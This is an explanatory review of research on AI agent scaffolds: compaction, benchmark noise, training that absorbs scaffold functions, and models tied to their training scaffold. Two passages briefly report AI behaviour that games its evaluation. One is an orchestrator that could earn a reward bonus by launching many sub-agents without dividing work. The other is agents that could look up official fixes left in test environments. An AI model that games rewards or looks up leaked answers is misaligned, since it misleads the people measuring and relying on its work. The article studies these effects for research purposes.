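# Whether scaffolding gains shrink as AI models are trained to act as agents

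## What a scaffold is and how its gain is measured

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, with a language model choosing each step. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, supplies everything else: the starting instructions, the means to run commands and open files, a record of what has happened so far, and a rule for when to stop. Engineers in 2026 more often call this software a "harness". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent built on a language model as a model coupled with a harness.

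In 2024 developers put much of their effort into hand-built scaffolds, because models at the time handled tools badly without them. Developers now train models directly on long tasks with tools, so it is unclear how much an elaborate scaffold still adds. Most of the evidence comes from coding, where tests can check whether the work succeeded. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass.

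### One run, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, handles a request. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex puts that request in a longer prompt, along with standing instructions for the model, a list of tools and their parameters, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the current directory. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to, for example, run a shell command that prints the README. If the reply is a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model replies with only a message, in this case one reporting that the diagram is in place.

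In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) implements the loop in 18 lines of Python for Ark, a small agent built for teaching and research. Each pass gets the model's next request. If the request is a special "finish" action, the loop stops. Otherwise, it runs the tool and stores the result. The run ends in an error if it reaches a maximum number of passes.

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the history every time. The total text sent over a run therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, although providers can reuse the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. A long task will also fill the model's context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once.

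The common remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold has a model summarise the history and carries on from the summary. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuous software development, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code compacted at about 80% of a 200,000-token window, and Codex CLI at about 90% of a 272,000-token one. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Compaction Theory* that summarising the full record afresh at each step would be too slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, summarising 800,000 tokens into 100,000 would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes. Scaffolds keep the old summary instead, so the model never again sees what that summary left out. To measure the loss, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context, ran Anthropic's compaction service on it, and then asked whether particular items had been there. The answers were close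 to guesswork. The test is harsh because a list of arbitrary items has no gist to summarise, while a coding session usually does.

### What a scaffold may add

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) sorts the source code of eleven scaffolds into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety controls, coordination of several agents, and ways for users to extend the product. Five additions come up most often in arguments about scores.

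- **Planning.** Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a task plan. All four of the model vendors' own scaffolds in the study have a planning mode, in which the agent drafts steps before it acts.
- **Typed tools.** A typed tool is a named function with fixed parameters, for instance one that takes a file path and the text to replace. Without it the model has to write the same edit as a shell command.
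- **Compaction.** Scaffolds differ even on whether to have it. Rombaut, in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of thirteen open-source scaffolds, made it a separate category only after finding explicit summarisation code in one of them, Aider, and none in another, OpenHands.
- **A reviewer.** OpenHands can now have a second model call judge a finished run and either stop or send the agent back to work. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, gives the usual reason for a separate reviewer: agents grade their own work too kindly.
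- **Several agents.** Claude Code can start further agents for parts of a job.

mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team that made SWE-bench, is one of the smallest scaffolds. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, with one tool, the command line, and a history that only grows. Claude Code has 43 typed tools, and Codex runs to about 1.1 million lines. But size is a poor measure of how much a scaffold helps the model. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code in the products serves safety, user experience and extensions. About three-fifths of OpenCode, an open-source product, consists of its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and its developer kit. They also note that mini-SWE-agent's reported scores fall in the same range as those of far larger systems. Those scores come from different models at different dates, so they show that a minimal scaffold can do well,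 but not what a larger one would add to the same model.

### Two views

One view holds that scaffolding gains shrink as models improve, because a scaffold part makes up for something the model cannot yet do, and training eventually removes the need for it. This view draws on an older argument that general training beats hand-built structure. According to the *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the same team's 2024 system, SWE-agent, relied on special tools and interfaces, but a year later, with more capable models, "a lot of this is not needed at all".

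The other view is that the scaffold still determines the score. Osmani writes that a decent model in a great scaffold beats a great model in a bad one, and that most of the gap between what models can do and what users see comes from the scaffold. Osmani grants that better models make particular parts of the scaffold obsolete, but expects new parts to replace them as models become able to do harder tasks. Guo and colleagues take a milder position and treat performance as a property of the model and scaffold together.

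The two camps often cite different measurements, and some of the disagreement goes away once these are kept apart.

### Gain, spread, native scaffolds and cost

The scaffolding gain is how much better a model does in an elaborate scaffold than in a minimal one on the same tasks. The scaffold spread is the difference between a model's best and worst scores across a set of scaffolds. A wide spread does not imply a large gain. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they built, and in R2E-Gym, a richer one. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym, a gain of 3 points. Mistral's coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, so its spread across the two scaffolds is almost 29 points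 but its gain is negative.

Spread also depends on which scaffolds are compared, since adding one can widen it but never narrow it. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a large scaffold swap, an experiment that changes the scaffold and keeps the model and tasks fixed. They tested seven general-purpose scaffolds with three models on 350 issues in eight programming languages, three times each. With every model, Hermes Agent came first and GenericAgent, which is designed to use few tokens, came last. The cost per solved task is the total bill divided by the number of solved tasks, so it includes the money spent on failures.

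| Model | Hermes Agent | GenericAgent | Spread (points) | Cost per solved task, Hermes Agent | Cost per solved task, GenericAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 62.8% | 38.5% | 24.3 | $0.47 | $0.29 |
| GLM 5.1 | 73.1% | 62.9% | 10.2 | $1.52 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.7% | 71.5% | 10.2 | $0.13 | $0.05 |

GenericAgent and a variant that Zheng and colleagues derived from it account for roughly half of each spread. Without these two, the spreads fall to 10.3 points for Qwen, 4.4 for GLM and 5.6 for DeepSeek. The seven scaffolds did not include mini-SWE-agent either, so the study measures the spread among scaffolds but not the gain over a bare command line.

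The scaffold that solved the fewest tasks was also the cheapest per solved task with all three models. Hermes Agent solved about 36 more tasks than GenericAgent with GLM and about 36 more with DeepSeek, but each extra solved task cost about $8.50 with GLM and about $0.67 with DeepSeek. The same gain in score can therefore cost a buyer more than ten times as much with one model as with another.

The last distinction is between native and generic scaffolds. A native scaffold is the one a model's own developer ships for it, such as Claude Code for Claude models, while a generic one is the same for every model. The SWE-bench team runs a "Bash Only" leaderboard that puts all models in mini-SWE-agent, because its original leaderboard mixed simple loops with elaborate systems and so could not compare models under the same conditions. *SWE-Milestone* pairs Claude models with Claude Code and GPT models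 with Codex CLI, which is closer to how people use them, but any difference it finds between Claude and GPT reflects both the model and its scaffold. When a model scores higher with a native scaffold than with a generic one, the gain may come from good design or from the model's familiarity with its developer's tools, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

### Ceilings and floors

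In a hypothetical example, a scaffold raises a weak model's benchmark score from 30% to 60% and a strong model's from 85% to 92%.

| Invented figures | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold | 30% | 85% |
| Elaborate scaffold | 60% | 92% |
| Gain in points | 30 | 7 |
| Odds ratio | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of failures removed | 43% | 47% |

In percentage points, the gain falls from 30 for the weak model to 7 for the strong one. It shrinks less when measured by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) with and without the elaborate scaffold. The weak model's odds go from 30:70 to 60:40, a factor of 3.5, and the strong model's go from 85:15 to 92:8, a factor of 2.0. The share of failures removed rises slightly, from 43% for the weak model (30 of 70) to 47% for the strong one (7 of 15).

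The gain in points shows how many more tasks will get done, while someone who has to clean up after the agent cares about the failures that remain. The odds ratio suits statistical models that treat a scaffold as a fixed addition to ability. Even when that addition stays the same, the gain in points can shrink. The odds ratio of 3.5 that raises the weak model by 30 points would raise the strong model by only 10, from 85% to about 95%. At that ratio, the gain is largest, at about 30 points, for a model that solves roughly 35% of the tasks on its own, and smaller for weaker and stronger models. A study that follows models from 35% up to 90% will therefore find a shrinking gain in points whether or not the scaffold has become less useful.

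Faulty tasks make this worse. If 5% of the invented benchmark had broken tests that no agent could pass, only 10 of the strong model's failures would have been fixable, and the scaffold would have fixed 70% of them, against 46% for the weak model. Real scores do get this high. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93 to 95% on 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so a better scaffold could add at most 7 points.

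A model may be too weak to use what its scaffold offers. Valente first developed Ark with two open-weight Qwen models, found their results generally unsatisfactory, especially on tasks that required strict adherence to the agent's response format, and switched to a commercial model. A scaffold with more tools and rules can require more of the ability that such models lack. Small gains for very weak and very strong models can therefore have opposite causes.

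### Chance

The same model in the same scaffold gets different scores when it is rerun on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve setups (three models, two scaffolds, two temperature settings) ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Setting it to zero should in theory make the output repeatable, but the scores still varied because the software that runs large models introduces small numerical differences.

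Small differences between runs grow because each step builds on the ones before. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B's reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework, was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Results on individual tasks therefore vary between runs far more than average scores do. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of the SWE-agent system with GPT-4 on a 300-task version of the benchmark. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but together they solved 32.7%. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. A scaffold that makes several attempts and submits one can score higher because of this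 variation, if its reviewer can tell good attempts from bad ones.

The typical standard deviation between runs in the study was 1.5 points, so two runs of the same setup will differ by up to about 4 points 95% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs of each setup, while a 2-point difference takes 9 and a 1-point difference takes 36. Showing that a gain has shrunk from one model to the next is harder because it involves four scores, each with its own noise. By the same arithmetic, showing that a gain fell from 6 points to 3 would take about eight runs of each of the four setups.

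Noise also inflates the spread, because the spread is the gap between the best and worst scores. Seven scaffolds of equal quality, each run once with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, would show a spread of about 4 points on average. With three runs averaged, as Zheng and colleagues did, the figure is about 2.3. Their 24.3 points on Qwen are far beyond that, but the 4.4 points that remain on GLM without the two outliers are weaker evidence of a real difference than they seem. The noise could also be larger on long tasks when a scaffold uses compaction, because the summary can differ from run to run. Neither scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues used has compaction, so their results don't include this source of variation.

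### Unequal footing

An adapter is the code that passes a benchmark's task to a scaffold and returns the answer in the form the benchmark expects. The choice of adapter can affect the score more than the choice of scaffold. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GLM 5.1 and OpenClaw, one of their seven scaffolds. With a minimal adapter, which passed on the task and expected the model to write out its changes as patch text, the pair solved 19.3% of the issues. With a full adapter, which let the model edit the files directly and then extracted the changes itself, the pair solved 71.2%. The model was the same in both cases, but under the minimal adapter 69% of its patches failed to apply, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line ending. The 52-point difference is more than twice the widest spread between the seven scaffolds, so a researcher who connected one scaffold carefully and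 another hastily could easily have reported it as a scaffold effect.

A comparison can favor one scaffold even when the same rules apply to all of them. Zheng and colleagues limited every scaffold to one hour per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenClaw averaged a little over nine minutes per task and DeepSeek's own scaffold about 26, so the limit probably cut off more of the slower scaffold's hard cases. Tuning can also make a comparison uneven. An automatic search produced the variant derived from GenericAgent, using feedback from the same 350 tasks on which the variant was then scored. The variant beat the original by 6.6 points on Qwen, but Zheng and colleagues warn against reading that as a win in a fair comparison.

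Tasks that leak their answers can inflate a scaffold's measured gain. Zheng and colleagues found that most of their test environments still contained the project's later history, including the official fix, where an agent could look it up. When they deleted that history and reran OpenClaw with eight models on the 300 affected tasks, Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. On the original tasks, a scaffold that made project history easier to browse could have gained several points without helping the model write better code.

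## How training moves scaffold functions into the model

Absorption is training that makes a model do by itself what a scaffold used to make it do. The view that scaffolding gains shrink relies on absorption. It assumes that scaffold parts make up for what the model cannot do, that reinforcement learning on whole tasks rewards the model for doing the same work without the scaffold, and that general methods tend to overtake hand-built structure. Each assumption depends on conditions that some scaffold parts meet and others don't.

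### What the argument needs

In a March 2026 description of agents that write software for hours at a time, an Anthropic engineer wrote that every scaffold component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, so the scaffold cleared the window and gave a new agent notes on the job so far. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, and the resets became unnecessary.

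This reasoning covers only parts that make up for a missing ability. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Martin gives other reasons for typed tools, which let the scaffold hold back a hard-to-reverse action until the user confirms it, show the user a question, or keep a structured log. Better models can weaken these reasons but don't remove them. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which a second Claude judges whether a command is safe, and Martin expects this to reduce the need for dedicated tools. An engineer may also have added a part that the model never needed. Removing such a part does no harm, so a removable part is evidence of absorption only if somebody showed that it once helped.

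In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a checker such as a test suite scores each attempt, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. If agents that reread their own patches pass the tests more often, training will strengthen the rereading even though nobody wrote a rule for it. This requires at least one successful attempt and a reliable checker, which exists for code and mathematics but not for, say, the look of a web page. The training setup must also leave the function to the model. If the scaffold runs the tests after every edit, an agent that would have run them itself gets no more reward than one that would not have. A model produces only text, so it can learn when to run a command and how to write it, but the scaffold still has to run it.

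The historical premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve performance. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, for instance, relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.

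Applied to agents, Sutton's argument implies that hand-written advice in a scaffold will do poorly in the long run. It doesn't imply that everything will move into the weights, because the winning approach in his chess example was search, run by special hardware and software. A scaffold that makes many attempts and picks the best also uses computation to get better results. Even a scaffold part that training later overtakes can be worth building if it is useful for a year.

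### Reflection and search

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of the harder games. With chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps, GPT-4 solved 4%. About 60% of these attempts had already failed after the first three words, such as "4 + 9", because 24 could no longer be reached from that step and the model kept writing from left to right without going back.

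Yao and colleagues put a search program around the model. At each of three steps, the program prompted GPT-4 to propose possible next equations and rate whether each could still lead to 24, then kept the five most promising and continued from those. With this program, GPT-4 solved 74% of the games. Part of this gain came from more computation. When Yao and colleagues drew 100 chain-of-thought answers per game and counted a game as solved if any was right, the success rate was 49%. The rest came from keeping several alternatives open and dropping the bad ones.

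Reasoning models now do much of this within one long answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek took a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The lab rewarded only a correct final answer and a fixed format that separated the reasoning from the answer. During training, the model's answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check results, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model learned to do this without a reflection loop around it, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes.

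When the DeepSeek researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score rose to 86.7%. This simple voting scaffold removed about two-fifths of the errors that remained after training.

An instruction to reason step by step should help less when a model already reasons at length without being told to. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, using 198 PhD-level science questions and asking each one 25 times per prompt. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. For models without built-in reasoning, the average improvement ranged from 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). For the three reasoning models, the changes were +2.9%, +3.1% and −3.3%, and answers took 20 to 80% longer with the step-by-step instruction.

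These results are consistent with training moving scaffold functions into the model, but they don't isolate that effect. Meincke and colleagues compared different models rather than the same model before and after training. Their baseline prompt also told the models not to think out loud. Many non-reasoning models think out loud by default, so part of the measured gain came from removing that instruction.

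### Tool use

Scaffolds used to include guidance on using tools, such as examples of correct calls and rules for when to make them. Training can replace this guidance, but the tools stay in the software. *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two training methods from 2025. ReTool trains a model to mix reasoning with running code. Search-R1 trains a model to search over several turns, and leaves the retrieved text out of the training objective because the model didn't write it.

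As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, by ordinary reinforcement learning in one unchanged scaffold. Training alone raised its average success rate from 31.9% to 49.0% on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, music or payments. The rate also rose from 56.9% to 64.0% on DBBench, a set of database tasks, and from 17.5% to 22.5% on SWE-Gym, a set of software engineering tasks.

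After training, the model more often looked up an interface's parameters before first using it (38% of AppWorld runs, up from 23%) and looped through all pages of a long result (34%, up from 14%). But it also repeated code more often (30%, up from 15%) and checked its last change less often (57%, down from 69%). An outcome reward strengthens whatever behavior happens to accompany success, including some habits that an engineer writing the prompt by hand would not have chosen.

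Commercial developers also train for tool use, but they publish little about how. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) lists software engineering, research and computer use among the agentic tasks the company trained the underlying model on. It doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effects of other changes.

A model that handles tools well can also take over decisions that the scaffold used to make. Martin reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could write code to filter tool results instead of taking all of them into its context. The model now decided what to read, but the gain depended on a scaffold that let it run code, so moving this decision into the model made that scaffold feature more valuable.

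### Compaction

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the coding model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. The model can compact its history repeatedly until a task is done, and it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in OpenAI's internal evaluations.

However, only part of the function has moved into the model. OpenAI says automatic compaction happens in its Codex applications, and Codex CLI's threshold of about 90% of the window suggests that the software controls when compaction starts. Training can improve the model's choice of what to keep and its ability to continue from a shortened history. But even a better-trained model can't fit everything in a long record into a short summary, so some of the loss that Tirmazi and colleagues measured will remain.

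OpenAI's published scores don't show how much compaction training helped. The company ran all its evaluations with compaction switched on. In its main comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the new model scored 77.9% and the previous model 73.7%, but the new model ran at its highest reasoning effort and the old one at a lower setting. Isolating the effect would require comparing the same model with and without compaction training, on tasks long enough to fill the context window.

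In Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% at every compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. These models differ in many ways besides compaction, so their scores reveal little about its effect. The flat result for Sonnet 4.5 is more informative, because it means that extra room for summaries didn't help a model that used it poorly. Anthropic attributes the later models' gains to better choices about what to remember. If that is right, training increased how much compaction added to the score, at least at first.

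### Coordinating several agents

In most products that run several agents, the scaffold defines the sub-agents in advance, and often the order of their work. In its announcement of Kimi K2.5, the Chinese lab Moonshot describes training a model to do this itself. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, splits a task into subtasks and creates sub-agents for them. Training updates only the orchestrator. Moonshot reports runs with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated tool calls, and says the system finishes broad web searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

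Rewarding only the final result didn't work well here, because the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The engineers therefore added a bonus for creating sub-agents. The orchestrator could then earn that bonus by launching many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so they added another for subtasks that sub-agents finished. Over the course of training they reduced both bonuses to zero, leaving only the reward for the task itself.

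They also changed the step count to include, at each stage, only the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest sub-agent. In an invented example, an orchestrator spends 3 steps launching three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 20 steps, so the count is 23 instead of 45. Splitting the 10-step job would not lower the count. Splitting the 20-step job in half would lower it to 15, plus the steps needed for one more launch.

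DeepSeek's model learned to reflect by being rewarded for correct answers, whereas Moonshot had to build its own ideas about good teamwork into the reward. Moonshot's approach moved human design from the scaffold to the training process, where it takes effort once instead of on every run.

There is little outside evidence on K2.5. The speed figures come from Moonshot's own tests, and the company released the swarm as a research preview. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists K2.5 as the only public industrial case it covers that explicitly discloses training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, but finds the details on data and ablations too sparse to reproduce the work. The survey also classes Claude Code's sub-agents as a scaffold feature, not as evidence that Anthropic trained the coordination.

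### Harness-S: borrowed scaffolds, then none

None of these developers published a comparison of the same model with and without the extra scaffold parts, before and after training. Zhang and colleagues did, with small models. They started from DeepSeek Harness, an open-source scaffold. Another language model read Qwen3.5-4B's failed runs, grouped the failures by cause and wrote modified scaffolds, each aimed at a few related causes. After three rounds they had 19 variants. One reminds the agent to keep reading until the last page of results, another tells it to apply all of a task's conditions together, and a third warns it to finish its checks and submit when three or fewer steps remain.

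The variants solve a problem in the arithmetic of training. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. For each task, the model makes eight attempts, and each earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The algorithm then computes each attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

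If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so the update pushes the model strongly toward what the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The model therefore learns nothing from tasks just beyond its ability, where it has the most to learn. In ordinary training on AppWorld, only 65% of the groups of attempts contained both successes and failures.

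When all eight attempts in the base scaffold fail, Harness-S has several language models vote on which eight scaffold variants suit the task. The model being trained then makes one attempt in each, and these attempts replace the failed group. If some succeed and others fail, the model can learn from the contrast. With this method, 79% of groups were usable, compared with 71% for a control that made eight more attempts in the base scaffold.

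The model's successful actions in these groups come from prompts that still contain the variant's extra rule or reminder, which doesn't guarantee that the model will act the same way without it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the trained model in the base scaffold on tasks it hadn't seen. On AppWorld, its average success rate was 56.9%, compared with 49.0% after ordinary training and 51.9% after the control with extra attempts. The control also needed more training runs (3,616 against 3,032), although this comparison excludes 4,010 runs used to search for variants. Exposure to different scaffolds wasn't enough on its own. When half of all training attempts ran in Claude Code, whether or not the task needed rescuing, the model scored 46.7% in the base scaffold, slightly worse than after ordinary training.

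How much the variants still add after training indicates how much the model has absorbed. Zhang and colleagues compared the base scaffold with the variant that the voting system ranked first for each task. The table gives that variant's lead in points for average success and for solving a task at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark | Model | At least once, before | At least once, after | Average, before | Average, after |
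|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 4B | 14.2 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| AppWorld | 9B | 11.5 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 4.7 |
| DBBench | 4B | 10.3 | 1.7 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| DBBench | 9B | 9.7 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| SWE-Gym | 4B | 5.6 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| SWE-Gym | 9B | 6.3 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

The lead shrank in every case, and a ceiling on the scores doesn't explain it. For the 4B model on AppWorld, the chosen variant removed 20% of failed attempts before training and 11% afterwards. It also removed 25% of the cases where the model failed a task in all three tries before training, but only 2% afterwards. After training, the variant hardly changed which tasks the model could solve in three tries, but it still made the model succeed more consistently. The lead fell least on SWE-Gym, the only software engineering benchmark. That 2.7-point fall could be chance, given 160 test tasks and a standard deviation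 of 1.4 to 1.7 points between runs.

### What carried over, and what stopped helping

Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the trained agents' behaviour in the base scaffold. The agents looked up an interface before using it in 68% of AppWorld runs, compared with 38% after ordinary training. The share of runs with repeated code fell to 10%, and the share in which agents checked their last change returned to its original level of 69%. In SWE-Gym runs where the usual tests were blocked, agents wrote their own checks 49% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary training. The share of runs in which agents read through all the pages rose only from 34% to 38%, so ordinary training had already taught most of that habit and the reminder could add little.

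In two cases, a skill learned in training carried over to a new task. During training, the model used a rescue variant to complete a task that required songs the user had liked that were also in the library or a playlist. On a new task in the base scaffold, it again selected only songs that met both conditions, while the ordinarily trained model sent a list that was too long. The model also learned to reset a Venmo password using codes from the user's email, and later did the same for an Amazon account. The ordinarily trained model requested the Amazon code and read the inbox but didn't change the password. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such transfer happens.

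Some scaffold variants helped the model before training but hurt it afterward. Before training, the voting system's second and third choices beat the base scaffold by 10.8 and 7.8 points on the share of AppWorld tasks solved at least once. After training, they trailed it by 1.5 and 2.7 points. This is probably because each variant fixed particular failures but broke some tasks that the base scaffold had handled, so it did more harm than good once the model stopped making those failures. The change also affected training. The model's final average score was 4.7 points lower when the voting system used descriptions of the variants from before training than when Zhang and colleagues updated those descriptions during training.

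This doesn't settle how far the lead would shrink against the best possible scaffold. The variants were based on the untrained model's failures, and nobody wrote new ones for the trained model's, so a fresh search might recover some of the lead. The trained 4B model still had failures to work on. In a separate check on 149 validation tasks, nine variants each solved 11 to 15 tasks that the base scaffold had failed, and together they solved 29. But picking the right variant in advance is much harder, and some of the 29 owe more to the nine extra attempts than to better scaffolds. The before-and-after comparison also covers only models that trained with the variants, so it doesn't show how much of the lead ordinary training would have removed.

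Harness-S is also a small and favorable test. Its models have 4 and 9 billion parameters, and on AppWorld the trained 4B model scored 56.9%, far below GPT-6-Sol's 76.3% in the same base scaffold. The scaffold variants share one execution system and differ mostly in rules and reminders, which are the easiest parts for a model to learn. The base is already a complete scaffold, so the shrinking lead over it doesn't measure the gain over a minimal one. The 4B model still beat the ordinarily trained model in Claude Code and OpenClaw, which it had not used in training, but it did worse there than in the scaffold it was trained in.

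## How training ties a model to the scaffold it was trained in

Scaffold dependence is the drop in a model's score when it runs outside the scaffold it was trained in, as happened with the 4B model that Zhang and colleagues trained. Because of this drop, training can produce a wide gap between a model's scores in two equally good scaffolds, even when neither supplies an ability the model lacks.

### Open models outside OpenHands

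Most public collections of recorded agent runs come from OpenHands. Developers of open coding models use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which an existing model learns to reproduce recorded runs token by token. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested how such models perform in other scaffolds. Their program, also called DCAS, translates messages between a scaffold and its model, so an unmodified copy of Claude Code can run an open model in place of Claude. They used SWE-bench Verified to compare four fine-tuned models and the two base models they were built from. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on OpenHands runs, Nex-N1 on runs in several formats, and SERA on data from another pipeline. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's scores.

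| Model (% solved) | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Spread (points) | Best ÷ worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 3.6 |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 6.3 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 27.8 | 2.1 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 35.2 | 3.3 |
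| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 2.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 2.4 |

Nebius's score fell from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser could not read, so most of its runs contained no usable action.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates the divergence, because each base model has a smaller spread than any model fine-tuned from it. That is true in percentage points but mostly false for the ratio of best to worst score. The best score of the untuned Qwen3-32B is 3.6 times its worst, a higher ratio than SERA's or Nex-N1's. SWE-Lego's ratio of 6.3 depends on the unreadable tool calls and drops to 1.4 without OpenCode. The odds ratio supports the claim better, since it is wider than the base model's for every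 fine-tuned model except SERA. Part of the growth in points comes from higher scores, because a model that never solves more than 29% of the tasks cannot have a spread of 40 points.

Fine-tuning also rarely made a model worse in the other scaffolds. Compared with its base model, Nebius gained 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, so it scores lower outside OpenHands mostly because it improved less there. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). SWE-Lego in OpenCode was the only case where a fine-tuned model scored below its base model. The OpenHands scores are less reliable than the others because Thangarajah and colleagues took all but one of them from published results and ran the other three scaffolds themselves.

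### Three experiments on planning

Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that planning habits explain much of the loss. They distinguish explicit planning, where the agent writes out a plan before it edits anything, from implicit planning, which covers how the agent divides up the work, when it stops exploring and what it does after a failure. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands spreads planning over the whole run, and mini-SWE-agent has no planning structure.

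Their first experiment always ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code and changed only the source of the plan. The model had up to 100 turns to fix each issue.

| Source of the plan | Solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, a larger open model | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The two Opus figures come from runs with and without the option for Claude Code to hand minor calls to another model. Sonnet's plans led to the same score either way.

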